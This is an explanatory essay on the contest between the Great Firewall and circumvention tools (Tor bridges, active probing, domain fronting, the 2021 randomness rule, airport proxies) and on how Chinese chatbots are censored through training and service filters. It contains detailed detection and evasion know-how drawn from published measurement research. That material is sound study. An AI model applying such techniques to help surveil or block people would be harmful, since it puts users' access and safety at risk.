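# The internet censorship arms race as an analogy for state control of AI

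## How the Great Firewall and evasion tools shaped each other

The Great Firewall is China's national system for inspecting and blocking internet traffic that crosses the country's border. People try to get past it with software and services called circumvention tools. Most of these rely on a proxy, a server that passes traffic between a user and a blocked site. For more than two decades, the firewall's operators and the tools' developers have kept changing their methods in response to each other, and people who study the contest usually call it an arms race.

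Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this history as an analogy but draw opposite conclusions from it. Governments want a say in what AI models output and who may use them, and China's government has long attempted something similar with the web through the Great Firewall.

### Two readings of one remark

Much of the argument relies on a joke US President Bill Clinton made in March 2000, in a speech urging Congress to grant China permanent normal trade status. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) predicted that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem" and wished China good luck with its crackdown on the internet: "That's sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." He said that the number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year and that trade would make the equipment cheaper.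 He also took the crackdown as evidence of how much the new technology threatened the status quo.

A similar prediction appears in writing about chatbots. The South China Morning Post opinion piece *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* contrasts keyword filtering with the "Whac-a-Mole" that a censor must play against a model whose output keeps changing. It argues that the harder the regulator presses, the less Chinese chatbots will be able to produce, but it does not predict that information will escape. Claudia Wilson, a public policy student at Yale, raised a more hopeful version at a talk whose transcript is on archive.tw. Wilson granted that events had proved Clinton "somewhat false", then asked the speaker about an earlier suggestion that language models might carry the truth into China.

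Another opinion piece, the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, draws the opposite conclusion from Clinton's mistake. It repeats his Jell-O line and replies that "the Chinese technology ecosystem did just that". It argues that if Chinese companies built a thriving internet under censorship, they will probably find ways to build AI under it too.

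The technical record of the firewall is messier than either reading suggests, since both treat it as a test that China passed or failed. Whether any of that record applies to AI depends on why particular moves worked. The engineers and journalists who compiled it were writing about networks, so applying their findings to AI requires a separate argument.

### Four ways to block a connection

A browser takes several steps to open a site, and a censor can interfere at each. The browser looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. It contacts that address, agrees on encryption with the server, and then sends its request for the page. Batke and Edelson point out in *Blocking Circumvention Technologies* that the DNS lookup and the site name in the encryption handshake are both sent unencrypted.

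The firewall can inject a false DNS answer, which sends the browser to the wrong address or to none. It can drop packets going to or from any address on a blocklist. It can read the site name in the handshake of an encrypted connection and cut the connection at that point. If a request is unencrypted, the firewall can also search the text for forbidden words and, when it finds one, send forged "reset" packets that make the computers close the connection.

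In *How China Is Blocking Tor*, Winter and Lindskog (2012) showed that one such keyword, "torproject.org", triggered blocking whichever server received it. The keyword is the address of the Tor anonymity network's website. From a rented server in China, they sent requests containing it to unrelated servers such as baidu.com, and forged resets ended the connections. A request for gmail.com sent to one of Tor's own web servers went through, as did a request with one letter of "torproject.org" removed. The encrypted version of the site still loaded in 2012.

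*Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) notes that deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of packets, handles heavy traffic less well than address blocking does. It also observes that the subtler methods depend on this cruder one. Without address blocking, people who disliked the controls on Weibo, a Chinese social network, could have switched to Facebook.

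Newer protocols take more computation to inspect. QUIC, which carries a growing part of web traffic, encrypts even its opening packets, although an observer can work out the key. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, by Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, reports that the firewall has blocked QUIC connections to particular domains since 7 April 2024 by decrypting these packets at scale. Because of the extra computation, the blocking becomes less effective under moderate traffic loads.

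### The contest over Tor

Tor sends a user's traffic through at least three volunteer-run servers, called relays, so that no single relay has the addresses of both ends of the connection. Censored users found that Tor also worked as a proxy with many entry points. Its weak point was that the list of relays was public, so censors could download it too.

On 25 September 2009, days before the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, the firewall blocked about 80% of the relays on Tor's public list, according to the Tor Project's *Tor partially blocked in China* (2009). Tor's developers had prepared for this with bridges, which are entry servers they leave off the public list so that censors cannot simply copy their addresses. When a user called the list a weakness, Dingledine (2009) replied in *(FWD) Tor partially blocked in China; change your relay's IP address?* that this was exactly why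 bridges existed. The Tor Project's *Picturing Tor censorship in China* (2009) reports that bridge use from China rose about seventyfold in a week.

Strangers in China must be able to learn bridge addresses, but a censor can pose as a stranger. Tor handed out a few addresses at a time through a website and by email. In March 2010 somebody appears to have harvested the website, and 4,121 email requests arrived within six hours from seemingly separate Gmail accounts. The Tor Project's *March 2010 Progress Report* (2010) cautioned that the emails might have come from ordinary users. By December, andrew (2010), writing from a Tor Project address in *tor is blocked in china*, had dropped that caution, putting the number at around 6,000 accounts and blaming the firewall's administrators. The earlier caution about the emails is safer. The evidence that the website was harvested is stronger, because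 by May the bridges listed there seemed to be on the firewall's blocklist, as andrew (2010) reported in *Bridges and China (new thread)*. Tor lost only some of its bridges, because it had divided them into pools with different distribution channels and held one pool in reserve.

Then the firewall's operators found a way to do without lists. On 4 October 2011 a user reported that brand-new, unpublished bridges stopped working within minutes of their first use from China. A researcher named Tim Wilde investigated that December, and Winter and Lindskog repeated and extended the work the following spring. The mechanism they describe has two stages:

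1. A Tor program opens its encrypted connection by announcing which ciphers it supports. At the time that announcement was unique to Tor, so inspection equipment at China's border could pick it out as a fingerprint.
2. Machines with Chinese addresses then connected to the suspected server and tried to start a Tor session. If the attempt succeeded, the firewall blocked that address and port.

The second stage is active probing, in which the censor connects to a suspected proxy and judges it by the reply. For 17 days in March 2012, Winter and Lindskog sent only Tor's opening message from inside China to their own bridge in Singapore. The bridge received 3,295 scans. Just over half came from a single address, and the rest came from addresses that almost never repeated, all in the networks of two state-run providers, so a bridge operator could hardly keep a list of scanners to ignore. The blocks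 also depended on continued scanning. When the researchers made a blocked bridge unreachable to the scanners, the firewall lifted the block after about 12 hours.

*Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) gives the likely reason the firewall probes suspected servers instead of cutting every connection that looks suspicious. When a tool hides inside ordinary encryption, a censor who blocks on appearance alone will also hit banks, shops and company networks. This harm to legitimate traffic or business is called collateral damage. Probing lets the censor start with a loose guess, because a second test catches the errors.

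Tor's developers responded with pluggable transports, add-ons that make Tor traffic harder to recognise. Some imitate another protocol and others make the traffic look random. Iran prompted the release of the first ones when it began filtering encrypted connections on 9 February 2012, according to the Tor Project's *Obfsproxy*. Ensafi and colleagues describe how the transports then developed. The earliest, obfs2, encrypted the whole stream again so that no recognisable header remained. But it sent the key first, so a censor could treat the opening bytes of any connection as a key, try to decrypt the next few, and check whether the result made sense. Its successor, obfs3, fixed this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper watches.

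Neither version could turn away a prober, since any client that followed the protocol got an answer. Logs from a researcher's server show probes of this kind from January 2013 onwards. The next generation, ScrambleSuit and obfs4, required the client to prove in its first message that it knew a secret. Users received the secret along with the bridge's address, so a prober that had only the address learned nothing useful.

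Smaller defences failed sooner. A program that Winter's team wrote to shield bridges from scanning had stopped working by November 2013, apparently because the firewall had begun to reassemble split messages, according to Karlstad University's *How the Great Firewall of China is Blocking Tor*. The censors also found proxies without analysing traffic. Batke and Edelson report that by 2015 the censors were running each new release of Tor's software to find the proxies it used, and that in 2016 they were reading the addresses in the published source code before the release came out. *Advancing Obfuscation Strategies to Counter China's Great Firewall* (2025) says that bridges, transports and domain fronting all offered "periods of reprieve", which seems true of the whole sequence.

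### Domain fronting and the companies in the middle

Domain fronting was a different kind of defence, relying more on the censor's reluctance to block permitted sites than on concealment. Batke and Edelson explain that a website's name appears three times when a browser opens an encrypted connection: in the DNS lookup, in the handshake, and in the request inside the encryption. A fronting tool put a permitted site's name in the two visible places and the blocked site's name in the encrypted request. The company that ran the permitted site received the request, found the inner name and passed the traffic on.

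For a while in the 2010s, Amazon, Google and Microsoft by default forwarded traffic that hid its real destination. The firewall could have blocked an unknown forwarding server without disrupting other services. But it couldn't separate the hidden traffic from the rest of Amazon's cloud, and blocking the whole cloud would have cut off many businesses, including ones that China's own economy used. Messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram got past censors by sending their traffic this way.

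Domain fronting could be detected. Ensafi and colleagues found probes that checked whether a server could front for Google's app-hosting service, and some makers of commercial filtering equipment learned to recognise one fronting tool by quirks in its handshake. But it was Google and Amazon, not better detection, that ended fronting at scale, by reconfiguring their systems in 2018 to refuse requests whose inner and outer names did not match. Batke and Edelson write that some observers attribute this change to pressure from Russia, so users in China may have lost a tool because of a dispute between American companies and a different government.

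Apple's position was similar. China has repeatedly forced the company to remove circumvention tools from its Chinese app store, and a better protocol doesn't help a user who cannot install the program. Batke and Edelson do not extend this to AI. If the comparison holds, the companies that stand between a state and a user are important, and so is what each would lose by refusing a government's demand.

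The Chinese government also keeps a list of approved technologies that let foreign businesses and some others reach blocked sites, probably under surveillance. This reduces the economic cost of blocking other traffic.

### The rule against fully encrypted traffic

The best-documented case of a censor managing its own collateral damage began in November 2021. By then many people in China used Shadowsocks and similar tools, which encrypt every byte from the first packet on, so the traffic has no recognisable header. Since May 2019 the firewall had picked out Shadowsocks traffic by the length and randomness of the first packet, then probed the server. The developers made their servers resist probing, and this defence worked from September 2020. On 6 November 2021, two days before a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users reported that their servers had become unreachable.

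Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the rule by sending made-up packets from rented machines in China to machines in San Francisco that accepted everything and sent no data back. They compared the traffic at both ends to see which packets had triggered a block. Blocks were easy to confirm because they covered the same client, server and port for up to 180 seconds. The same packet triggered blocking only some of the time, so the team tried each one up to 25 times before concluding that it did not.

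In one experiment, researchers sent 256 packets, each made of a different byte value repeated a hundred times. Forty of them triggered blocking, and all forty byte values had exactly four of their eight bits set to 1. Random data averages four 1s per byte, so the firewall was counting bits as a rough test of randomness. The other 30 byte values with four 1s did not trigger blocking, and all of them were printable characters (letters, digits and punctuation).

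More tests of this kind filled in the rest. The firewall had no definition of a circumvention tool at all. It had a list of excuses, and it let a connection continue if the first data packet met any one of them:

- the packet averaged 3.4 or fewer 1s per byte, or 4.6 or more;
- its first six bytes were printable characters;
- more than half of its bytes were printable;
- it contained a run of more than 20 printable bytes;
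- its opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the standard protocols of the web.

Any remaining traffic could be blocked. The bit-counting band is crude but well chosen. For random 50-byte packets, the average number of bits set to 1 per byte has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the band from 3.4 to 4.6 reaches three standard deviations either side of the mean and includes nearly all such packets. Ordinary web traffic falls well outside the band; the opening message of Google's Chrome browser, for example, averaged 1.56.

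Three figures from the study are easy to confuse. The team scanned a tenth of the internet's older-style addresses, got clear results for 5.5 million, and found that 98% of those were never subject to the rule. The affected addresses were in popular data centres that rent servers to individuals, where people put proxies. A suspect connection to an affected address had a 26.3% chance of triggering a block. In a simulation, the inferred rules would have blocked about 0.6% of the 1.7 billion connections the team analysed at the University of Colorado Boulder, and nearly all of the blocked connections were presumably innocent.

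That 0.6% error rate would have blocked many legitimate connections if the firewall had applied the rule to all traffic. Suppose one connection in a thousand belonged to a proxy. Among a million connections, the rule would catch at most 1,000 proxy connections and about 6,000 legitimate ones. Restricting the rule to a few data centres removed most of those errors. Blocking only 26.3% of matching connections, chosen at random, removed about three quarters of the rest with little loss of effectiveness, because a proxy user opens many connections. The chance of getting ten in a row through was about one in twenty, and each block shut the user out for minutes. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the firewall blocked at random to reduce these errors, or more simply to save computing power, and both could be true.

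To test the reconstructed rules, the team took 442,928 distinct packet openings that the rules marked for blocking and sent each through the real firewall. All but one triggered a block, and the exception revealed an exemption the team had missed. This result strongly supports the rules. The 0.6% figure is less certain as an estimate for China, since a campus in Colorado may not carry the same mix of traffic.

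Wu and colleagues shared their findings with developers on 13 January 2022, and by the next day three projects had added an option that made their traffic fit an exemption. The researchers called this simple fix a stopgap that the censor could defeat fairly easily, but it still worked in February 2023. The firewall's operators had meanwhile begun blocking a wider set of tools by some other fingerprint in October 2022, and on 15 March 2023 they stopped applying the 2021 rule. A later timeline by Wu and colleagues places the end two days after Xi Jinping's re-election as president. The dates suggest that political events determined the timing of the blocking, though Batke and Edelson list the reason for the stop as unknown.

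### What measurement can and cannot establish

Experiments like these can identify a blocking method and date it, sometimes to the day. They are less reliable for showing how evenly the firewall applies a method. Winter and Crandall (2012), in *The Great Firewall of China*, stress that filtering in China varies by place and over time, while most measurements start from a handful of rented servers in data centres. Winter and Lindskog also acknowledged that a censor who noticed the tests could falsify the results.

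Outside observers also cannot see how the censor decides what to block. Batke and Edelson describe 2020 research on Shadowsocks in which the firewall blocked only 3 of 63 test servers, although many had received a flurry of probes. The researchers could only guess whether a person made the final choice or some versions of the software had resisted the probes.

These methods are least able to count users. A researcher can prove that a tool works from one machine in Beijing without learning whether a thousand people use it or ten million. The tools' own statistics are of limited help. Tor's seventyfold jump in bridge use in 2009 was a relative figure, and the project could only estimate "10000+" users from it. *How to read our China usage graphs*, a later Tor Project post, explained that a low line for China reflected a shortage of obfs3 bridges, though many readers would have taken it for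 a successful block, and that the graph left out some people who were connecting without trouble.

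## How many people get past the firewall, and what AI adds to censorship

On 11 September 2025 somebody leaked about 600 gigabytes of files from two organisations that help build the Great Firewall. One was Geedge Networks, a company whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the firewall. The other was MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied many of Geedge's staff. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history. A small part of it bears on how many people get past the firewall, which network experiments cannot measure.

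In 2022 and 2023 Geedge monitored traffic on the three big carriers in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the Chinese state has sent many Uyghurs to detention camps. Its analysts summarised the results each week. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) studies the leaked summaries for January to July 2023, which cover China Unicom and China Mobile but not China Telecom.

### A ceiling and a floor

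Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the total in those months and never reached 6%. Batke and Edelson treat the 4% as an upper limit on VPN traffic to banned foreign sites, because all such traffic has to leave the country and some of the traffic that left was going to sites China does not block. The summaries also omit traffic that stayed inside Xinjiang, and including it would lower the foreign share further.

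But this is a ceiling on data, and people use different amounts of data for different purposes. Someone who watches Chinese videos all evening and reads a foreign newspaper through a VPN for ten minutes is a VPN user whose traffic is almost entirely domestic. If 10% of people used VPNs for a tenth of their data, and used as much data overall as everyone else, VPN traffic would be 1% of the total, well under the ceiling. Batke and Edelson conclude that the share of VPN users is in the low single digits, which may be right, but the 4% figure doesn't prove it.

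Their lower figure comes from a different count, Geedge's record of how many internet addresses contacted each of a list of foreign services, most of them blocked. Google had the most, about 48,000 a day. One person may visit several services, so Batke and Edelson used the Google number alone as their minimum. They doubled it to allow for the missing carrier and rounded up to 100,000 daily VPN users, or about 0.4% of a population of 25 million.

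This is a doubtful minimum for the number of VPN users. The 48,000 addresses exchanged about 82 gigabytes a day with Google, an average of 1.7 megabytes each, which is less than one search takes. A few heavy users accounted for much of that, so the typical address exchanged even less. Batke and Edelson strongly suspect that most of the connections failed after people briefly got through a gap in the firewall. Those people probably had no working VPN and shouldn't be counted.

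But the count also leaves people out, which lowers the figure. Black-market VPNs hide their users' destinations, so Geedge could not have seen those users contacting Google. The people it did see reaching Google were probably using state-approved VPNs. Counting addresses is also different from counting people, because one user may appear under different addresses at home and at the office, while mobile carriers often put many customers behind a single address. The 100,000 is a rough guess at the scale of VPN use, and the true number could be higher or lower.

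Xinjiang may also be unrepresentative of China, because the authorities there have punished people severely for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson argue that the automated blocking was much the same across China in 2023, so any gap between Xinjiang and elsewhere came mostly from fear. They reason that even a rate two or three times higher elsewhere would probably still be in single digits. They chose that multiplier without data from another province, and they expect more VPN use in places such as Guangdong, where software engineers use VPNs to write and share code. The advocacy group Human Rights in China accepts the finding for Xinjiang in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026), but warns that the region's repression "significantly limits the applicability" to the rest of China.

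### Older estimates and the airport market

Earlier estimates of the share of internet users who get past the firewall range from 30%, in 2015 and 2018, to 3%, in 2022. Batke and Edelson note in *Evading the Locknet* that such estimates often rest on small samples, online surveys or unexplained methods. Some of the drop is probably real, because the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017. Lantern, a circumvention tool run from abroad, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later, though its former users may have moved to something else.

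Many people now use airports, the Chinese slang for black-market proxy services sold by subscription. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly evade the firewall and found that 55% used airports. They also found that 55% of respondents ran their own proxy servers, which takes skill that most internet users lack. The team recruited respondents through forums and channels devoted to circumvention, and it warns against generalising to the wider population. We can therefore use the survey to compare how popular each tool is among enthusiasts, but not to estimate what share of China's population uses any of them.

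The market for "airports", the paid proxy services people use to get past the firewall, is easier to measure than the number of customers. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 working airport websites, though people in the trade estimate that there are several hundred operators. Respondents who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. Most airports take Alipay or WeChat Pay, which tie the payment to a real identity. One payment page was disguised as a liquor and tobacco shop. In tests from Beijing, the median download speed was 132 megabits per second through an airport and 64 through a direct connection abroad. In the slowest hour of the day, the speeds were 72 and 7.

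Airports are probably this fast because of how they route traffic. The customer connects to a server inside mainland China, and the operator carries the traffic abroad, reportedly over leased private lines that avoid the congestion at the firewall. Of the entry servers that Habib and colleagues located, 92% were on the mainland.

With this layout, a person in Xinjiang who connected to an airport's entry server in Guangdong would have appeared in Geedge's summaries as sending traffic to another Chinese province. If this happened at all, Geedge counted some evasion as domestic traffic, and the real ceiling is higher than 4%. Habib and colleagues took their measurements in 2025 and do not discuss the Xinjiang data, so how common this was there in 2023 is unknown.

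People who get past the firewall may also find that some sites are still blocked. Habib and colleagues tried 368 sites through 15 airports and found that 13 of the airports blocked at least one. Twelve blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and nine blocked news outlets. Some operators seem to do this from conviction and others to avoid official attention. Their customers may not mind, since many are paying for Netflix or ChatGPT. Even an exact count of airport users would therefore overstate how many people read banned news.

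### Why a leaky firewall can still work

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts offers an explanation of why evasion is rare even if it is cheap and available. She distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear works through punishment, flooding buries unwelcome information under other material, and friction uses cost, delay or inconvenience to deter most people from reaching content without making it unreachable. A dissident or a researcher will put up with friction, but most people have only a mild interest in political news and will read something else instead, often without noticing that they have been steered. Friction also lets the government avoid the resentment that arrests would cause.

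On this account, showing that a tool can defeat the firewall does little to show whether censorship works. Much of what Batke and Edelson report is consistent with this. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that foreign sites such as Google were inaccessible. One user of a circumvention tool set up a family chat on Signal, but the parents gradually went back to WeChat, where everything else was happening. The mother disapproved of censorship but didn't want to make the effort to keep using Signal.

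Making banned sites easier to reach does not necessarily lead people to visit them. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, reports a field experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen students free access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news.

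Chen and Yang also let some students earn money for a few months by answering quizzes on stories covered by foreign news sites. These students began reading the sites and kept reading them after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events and grew more sceptical of the government. They had evidently undervalued the sites before trying them. But little of what they learned spread to their roommates, and Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens had access.

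The experiment complicates Roberts's argument but does not refute it. Price was not the main reason these students didn't read foreign news, since most ignored it even when it was free. But weak demand also explains why a small obstacle is enough to keep people away. Students at good universities in the capital are not typical. Still, one might expect them to be more curious about foreign news than most people, which makes the low take-up more striking.

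Suddenly blocking something people already use can instead increase their access to censored information. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, William Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that millions of Chinese users acquired VPNs to get back onto Instagram, which also gave them access to other blocked sites. Many of them joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years before. People who had shown no interest in politics began to read blocked Wikipedia pages on political subjects and follow Chinese activists. The study was not an experiment, but the change was so abrupt that it is hard to find another cause.

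The two studies differ in what people were used to. Instagram's users knew what they had lost, while most of Chen and Yang's students had never read the foreign press. Friction works best when a government imposes it before people come to depend on a service and provides a domestic substitute.

The reverse also happened in Xinjiang, on a small scale. In late May and early June 2023, WhatsApp's user numbers there rose by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson guess that a new tool had briefly worked or that a technical change had let more traffic through. Even where people were frightened, they took up the service as soon as they could reach it. At its peak, WhatsApp still made up only about 0.1% of all traffic.

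### The 2026 crackdown

The Chinese authorities relied more on fear in 2026, but that year's campaign began with the telecoms carriers. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* summarises leaked or reported documents that describe a meeting on 7 April between the industry ministry and the three big carriers about unauthorised cross-border connections. A notice attributed to Shaanxi Telecom and a hosting provider ordered customers to block all traffic to anywhere outside the mainland or lose their service without a refund. Nobody has confirmed that the documents, including the notice, are genuine.

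Airports suffered widespread outages that month. Lantern (2026) summarises a circumvention blog that blamed orders to cut the leased lines in Guangdong and said the firewall's traffic inspection had not changed. This is second-hand evidence from people in the trade, but it fits what Habib and colleagues found, because an airport that avoids the firewall by leasing a line depends on the company it leases from. At the end of April LetsVPN, a well-known circumvention service, left mainland China. Its operators said they had spent 20 days testing and adjusting their systems almost hourly, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* for that month.

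From September the pressure moved to users. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), whose title includes the slogan "to use it is to break the law", compiles a timeline from posts by a popular account on X. It reports that universities told students that using a VPN was illegal whatever the purpose, and that they could lose a scholarship, a postgraduate place or a government job if it went on their record. One college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that could search cross-border browsing by account, profile individuals and recognise at least 200 "airports" (slang for proxy services).

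A team that runs an X account searched the procurement notices of 2,952 universities and found that 228, about 8%, had bought or renewed VPN monitoring within a year. China Digital Times, which reports the count in *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), sees a shift from blocking evasion to tracing and punishing it. The article also covers the jailing of a contributor to Hysteria, an open-source proxy protocol that some "airports" (commercial proxy services) use. According to the project, he was sentenced to three and a half years in October.

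Tender documents show what a college wanted to buy, and the equipment may do less than they specify. No one has yet measured whether the campaign reduced VPN use. Roberts's work suggests that open threats are risky for the government, because they make people aware that it has something to hide, whereas friction mostly goes unnoticed.

### Reading posts with a language model

Most censorship in China happens on domestic platforms, where users evade it by disguising what they write rather than where their traffic goes. *Evading the Locknet* describes a 2024 survey in which people reported using homophones, allegories about historical figures, and pictures of text. These tricks work well against a list of forbidden words but should work less well against a language model, which can often tell that a sentence about an emperor is really about the current president.

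Some evidence suggests that somebody in China is building such a system. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, March 2025) describes a dataset of about 133,000 pieces of Chinese text that a security researcher found in an unsecured database. It came with instructions for a language model to flag material on sensitive political, social and military subjects, with priorities that included food safety scandals, labour disputes and political satire. Among the examples were complaints about corrupt local police and an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which can refer to the fall of a regime.

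The database sat on a server belonging to Baidu, a Chinese technology company, but Baidu rents out servers, so this does not identify the owner. The files described the purpose as "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda, and the latest entries dated from December 2024. The leak is good evidence that someone wanted to use a model to review text for censorship. It does not establish who made the dataset or whether a platform ever used the system, and it included no accuracy figures.

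### Why false alarms limit traffic detection

AI might also help the firewall detect evasion in encrypted traffic by learning patterns in the size, direction and timing of packets. The rarity of evasion limits how useful this can be, as with the firewall's 2021 rule against fully encrypted traffic. Suppose 10 million connections cross the border, 10,000 of them are evasion, and a detector catches 99% of the evasion but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 9,900 evading connections and flag 99,900 innocent ones, so about ten in every eleven alarms would be false.

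If the error rate on innocent connections falls to 0.01%, the detector still finds 9,900 cases of evasion, but false alarms drop to 999, and about nine in ten alarms are correct. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would find only 100 more cases. For a censor worried about collateral damage, an AI system that is better at recognising evasion is of little use unless it also raises far fewer false alarms.

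As fewer people evade censorship, false alarms make up a larger share of the connections a detector flags. If a crackdown reduced evasion to 1,000 connections in 10 million, the improved detector would correctly flag 990 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Censors have older ways to limit false alarms, such as watching only suspicious networks or confirming a guess by active probing, and a machine-learning detector could serve as the first stage of such a system. It would be less useful against an "airport" (a commercial proxy service) whose traffic crosses the border on a leased line, where one order to a telecoms company can do more.

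If a university's monitoring system wrongly flags a student by name, the student has to explain the alarm, whereas someone whose connection the firewall wrongly cuts can just reload the page. China Digital Times relays a post by a student in Zhejiang who said a college had summoned them for visiting "sensitive" foreign websites. The student said they had installed no circumvention software and had only opened an English exam's website and the immigration sites of New Zealand and Australia.

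### Machine learning on the evaders' side

Developers of circumvention tools can use the same techniques. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) describes a system that learns the traffic patterns of ordinary web servers and makes each proxy imitate a different one. The researchers built it from about 12 million connections recorded at an American internet provider and tested it between two of their own machines. One known method of spotting proxies caught over 85% of the undisguised traffic while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary connections. It caught about 3% of the disguised traffic.

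After training on examples of every pattern the proxies were imitating, a different detector caught 77% of proxy connections at the same error rate, compared with 8% when the imitated services were new to it. The defence therefore depends on keeping the choice of patterns secret, much as Tor depends on keeping its bridge addresses off the public list. Even a detector that catches 77% would produce 99,900 false alarms and only 7,700 hits in the example of 10 million connections. Hussain and colleagues say that a censor needs a low error rate because proxy traffic is rare.

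*One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (Ling, Gan and Qian, 2026) adapts an AI image editor to the same purpose. The system turns the headers of a stream of packets into a picture, alters the picture to look more like permitted traffic, and converts it back. Simple detectors often missed the disguised traffic completely. A deep-learning detector caught between 80% and 92% of it with the false-alarm rate held to 0.1% or less, and another common type of detector caught at least 94%. But the test set had only 800 innocent samples, so a single false alarm would have made the rate 0.125%. That is too few samples to show whether the detectors could reach the false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand that a national censor might need.

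Neither team tested its system against the Great Firewall. Ling and colleagues used simulated censors, some modelled on published accounts of how the firewall behaves. Hussain and colleagues had no comparable traffic recordings from a censored country.

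## Can a state control what an AI model says?

Censors and the people who evade them both use AI as a tool, but chatbots are also a new target for censorship. In 2023 several Western commentators expected China to censor its chatbots badly, either losing control of them or crippling them.

The argument that censorship would hold back Chinese chatbots started from how unpredictable language models are. A search engine points to pages that already exist, so a censor can read them and remove some. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and as VICE noted, even its developers cannot necessarily control what it produces. *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, warned that censorship might "dramatically hinder" Chinese language models. Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, argued in the South China Morning Post that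 these models depend on information and that censorship would leave China with "small language models". After the BBC found that Baidu's Ernie Bot kept dodging political questions, Language Log's *Chatbot censorship in China* (2023) called Chinese chatbots "certain to be inferior". A reader replied that ChatGPT hadn't really answered two of the same questions either.

Others doubted the prediction early on. TIME suggested that a chatbot trained only on text from inside the Great Firewall would produce more party propaganda. Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, argued in the South China Morning Post that censorship hardly affects industrial uses of AI, such as a Huawei model that monitors coal mines for faults. Early in 2024 Nancy Yu tested four Chinese models for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* and found that the best of them was close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not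 trigger censorship. Control did make answers to political questions worse. When Yu asked one service whether China has the rule of law, its answer included the phrase "the rule of Frosty".

By late 2026 the prediction about quality had failed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and it scored 57 on a composite of nine tests. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, only two models scored higher, both American, with 60 and 59. Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi in October (China Daily, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*, 2026). Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

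Censorship may have made Chinese models worse, since nobody knows how good they would have been without it. But a model can write good code without giving a candid account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and any loss in quality was evidently small enough for Chinese companies to stay near the front. The other half of the prediction was that censors would be unable to control the models' output.

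### What the rules require

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They ban content that incites subversion or separatism and require services to uphold "core socialist values" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Before launch, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In its audits, the regulator checks for a high rate of acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

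The final rules were softer than the April 2023 draft, which, as Lu noted, had stricter requirements for training data and accuracy. Companies must still work out how to comply, and they can do so in three ways. They can control the training data, which is the text a model learns from. They can train the model to decline or sidestep certain requests. They can also add a service filter, a check outside the model that blocks prompts or answers in a deployed chatbot. Someone who downloads a model gets the effects of its training but not the company's filter.

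### Filters around the model

Service filters most resemble older censorship. In 2023 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 presented a filter that disconnected the chat if an answer contained a sensitive word. Mind Matters (2023) reports that the company updated its word list every ten minutes and shared it with the government's internet monitor, and that human reviewers checked answers the filter had let through.

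In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for such filters in five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they sent all 240 versions to each chatbot five times. They decrypted the traffic reaching their browser to compare what each service sent with what it displayed. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

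Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The study counted only overt blocks, and a model can give the official line without one, so Doubao's low figure does not mean that it answers freely. Kimi's figure is relevant to the 2023 prediction because its developer, which came closest to the American leaders in 2026, had been running one of the heavier filters a year earlier.

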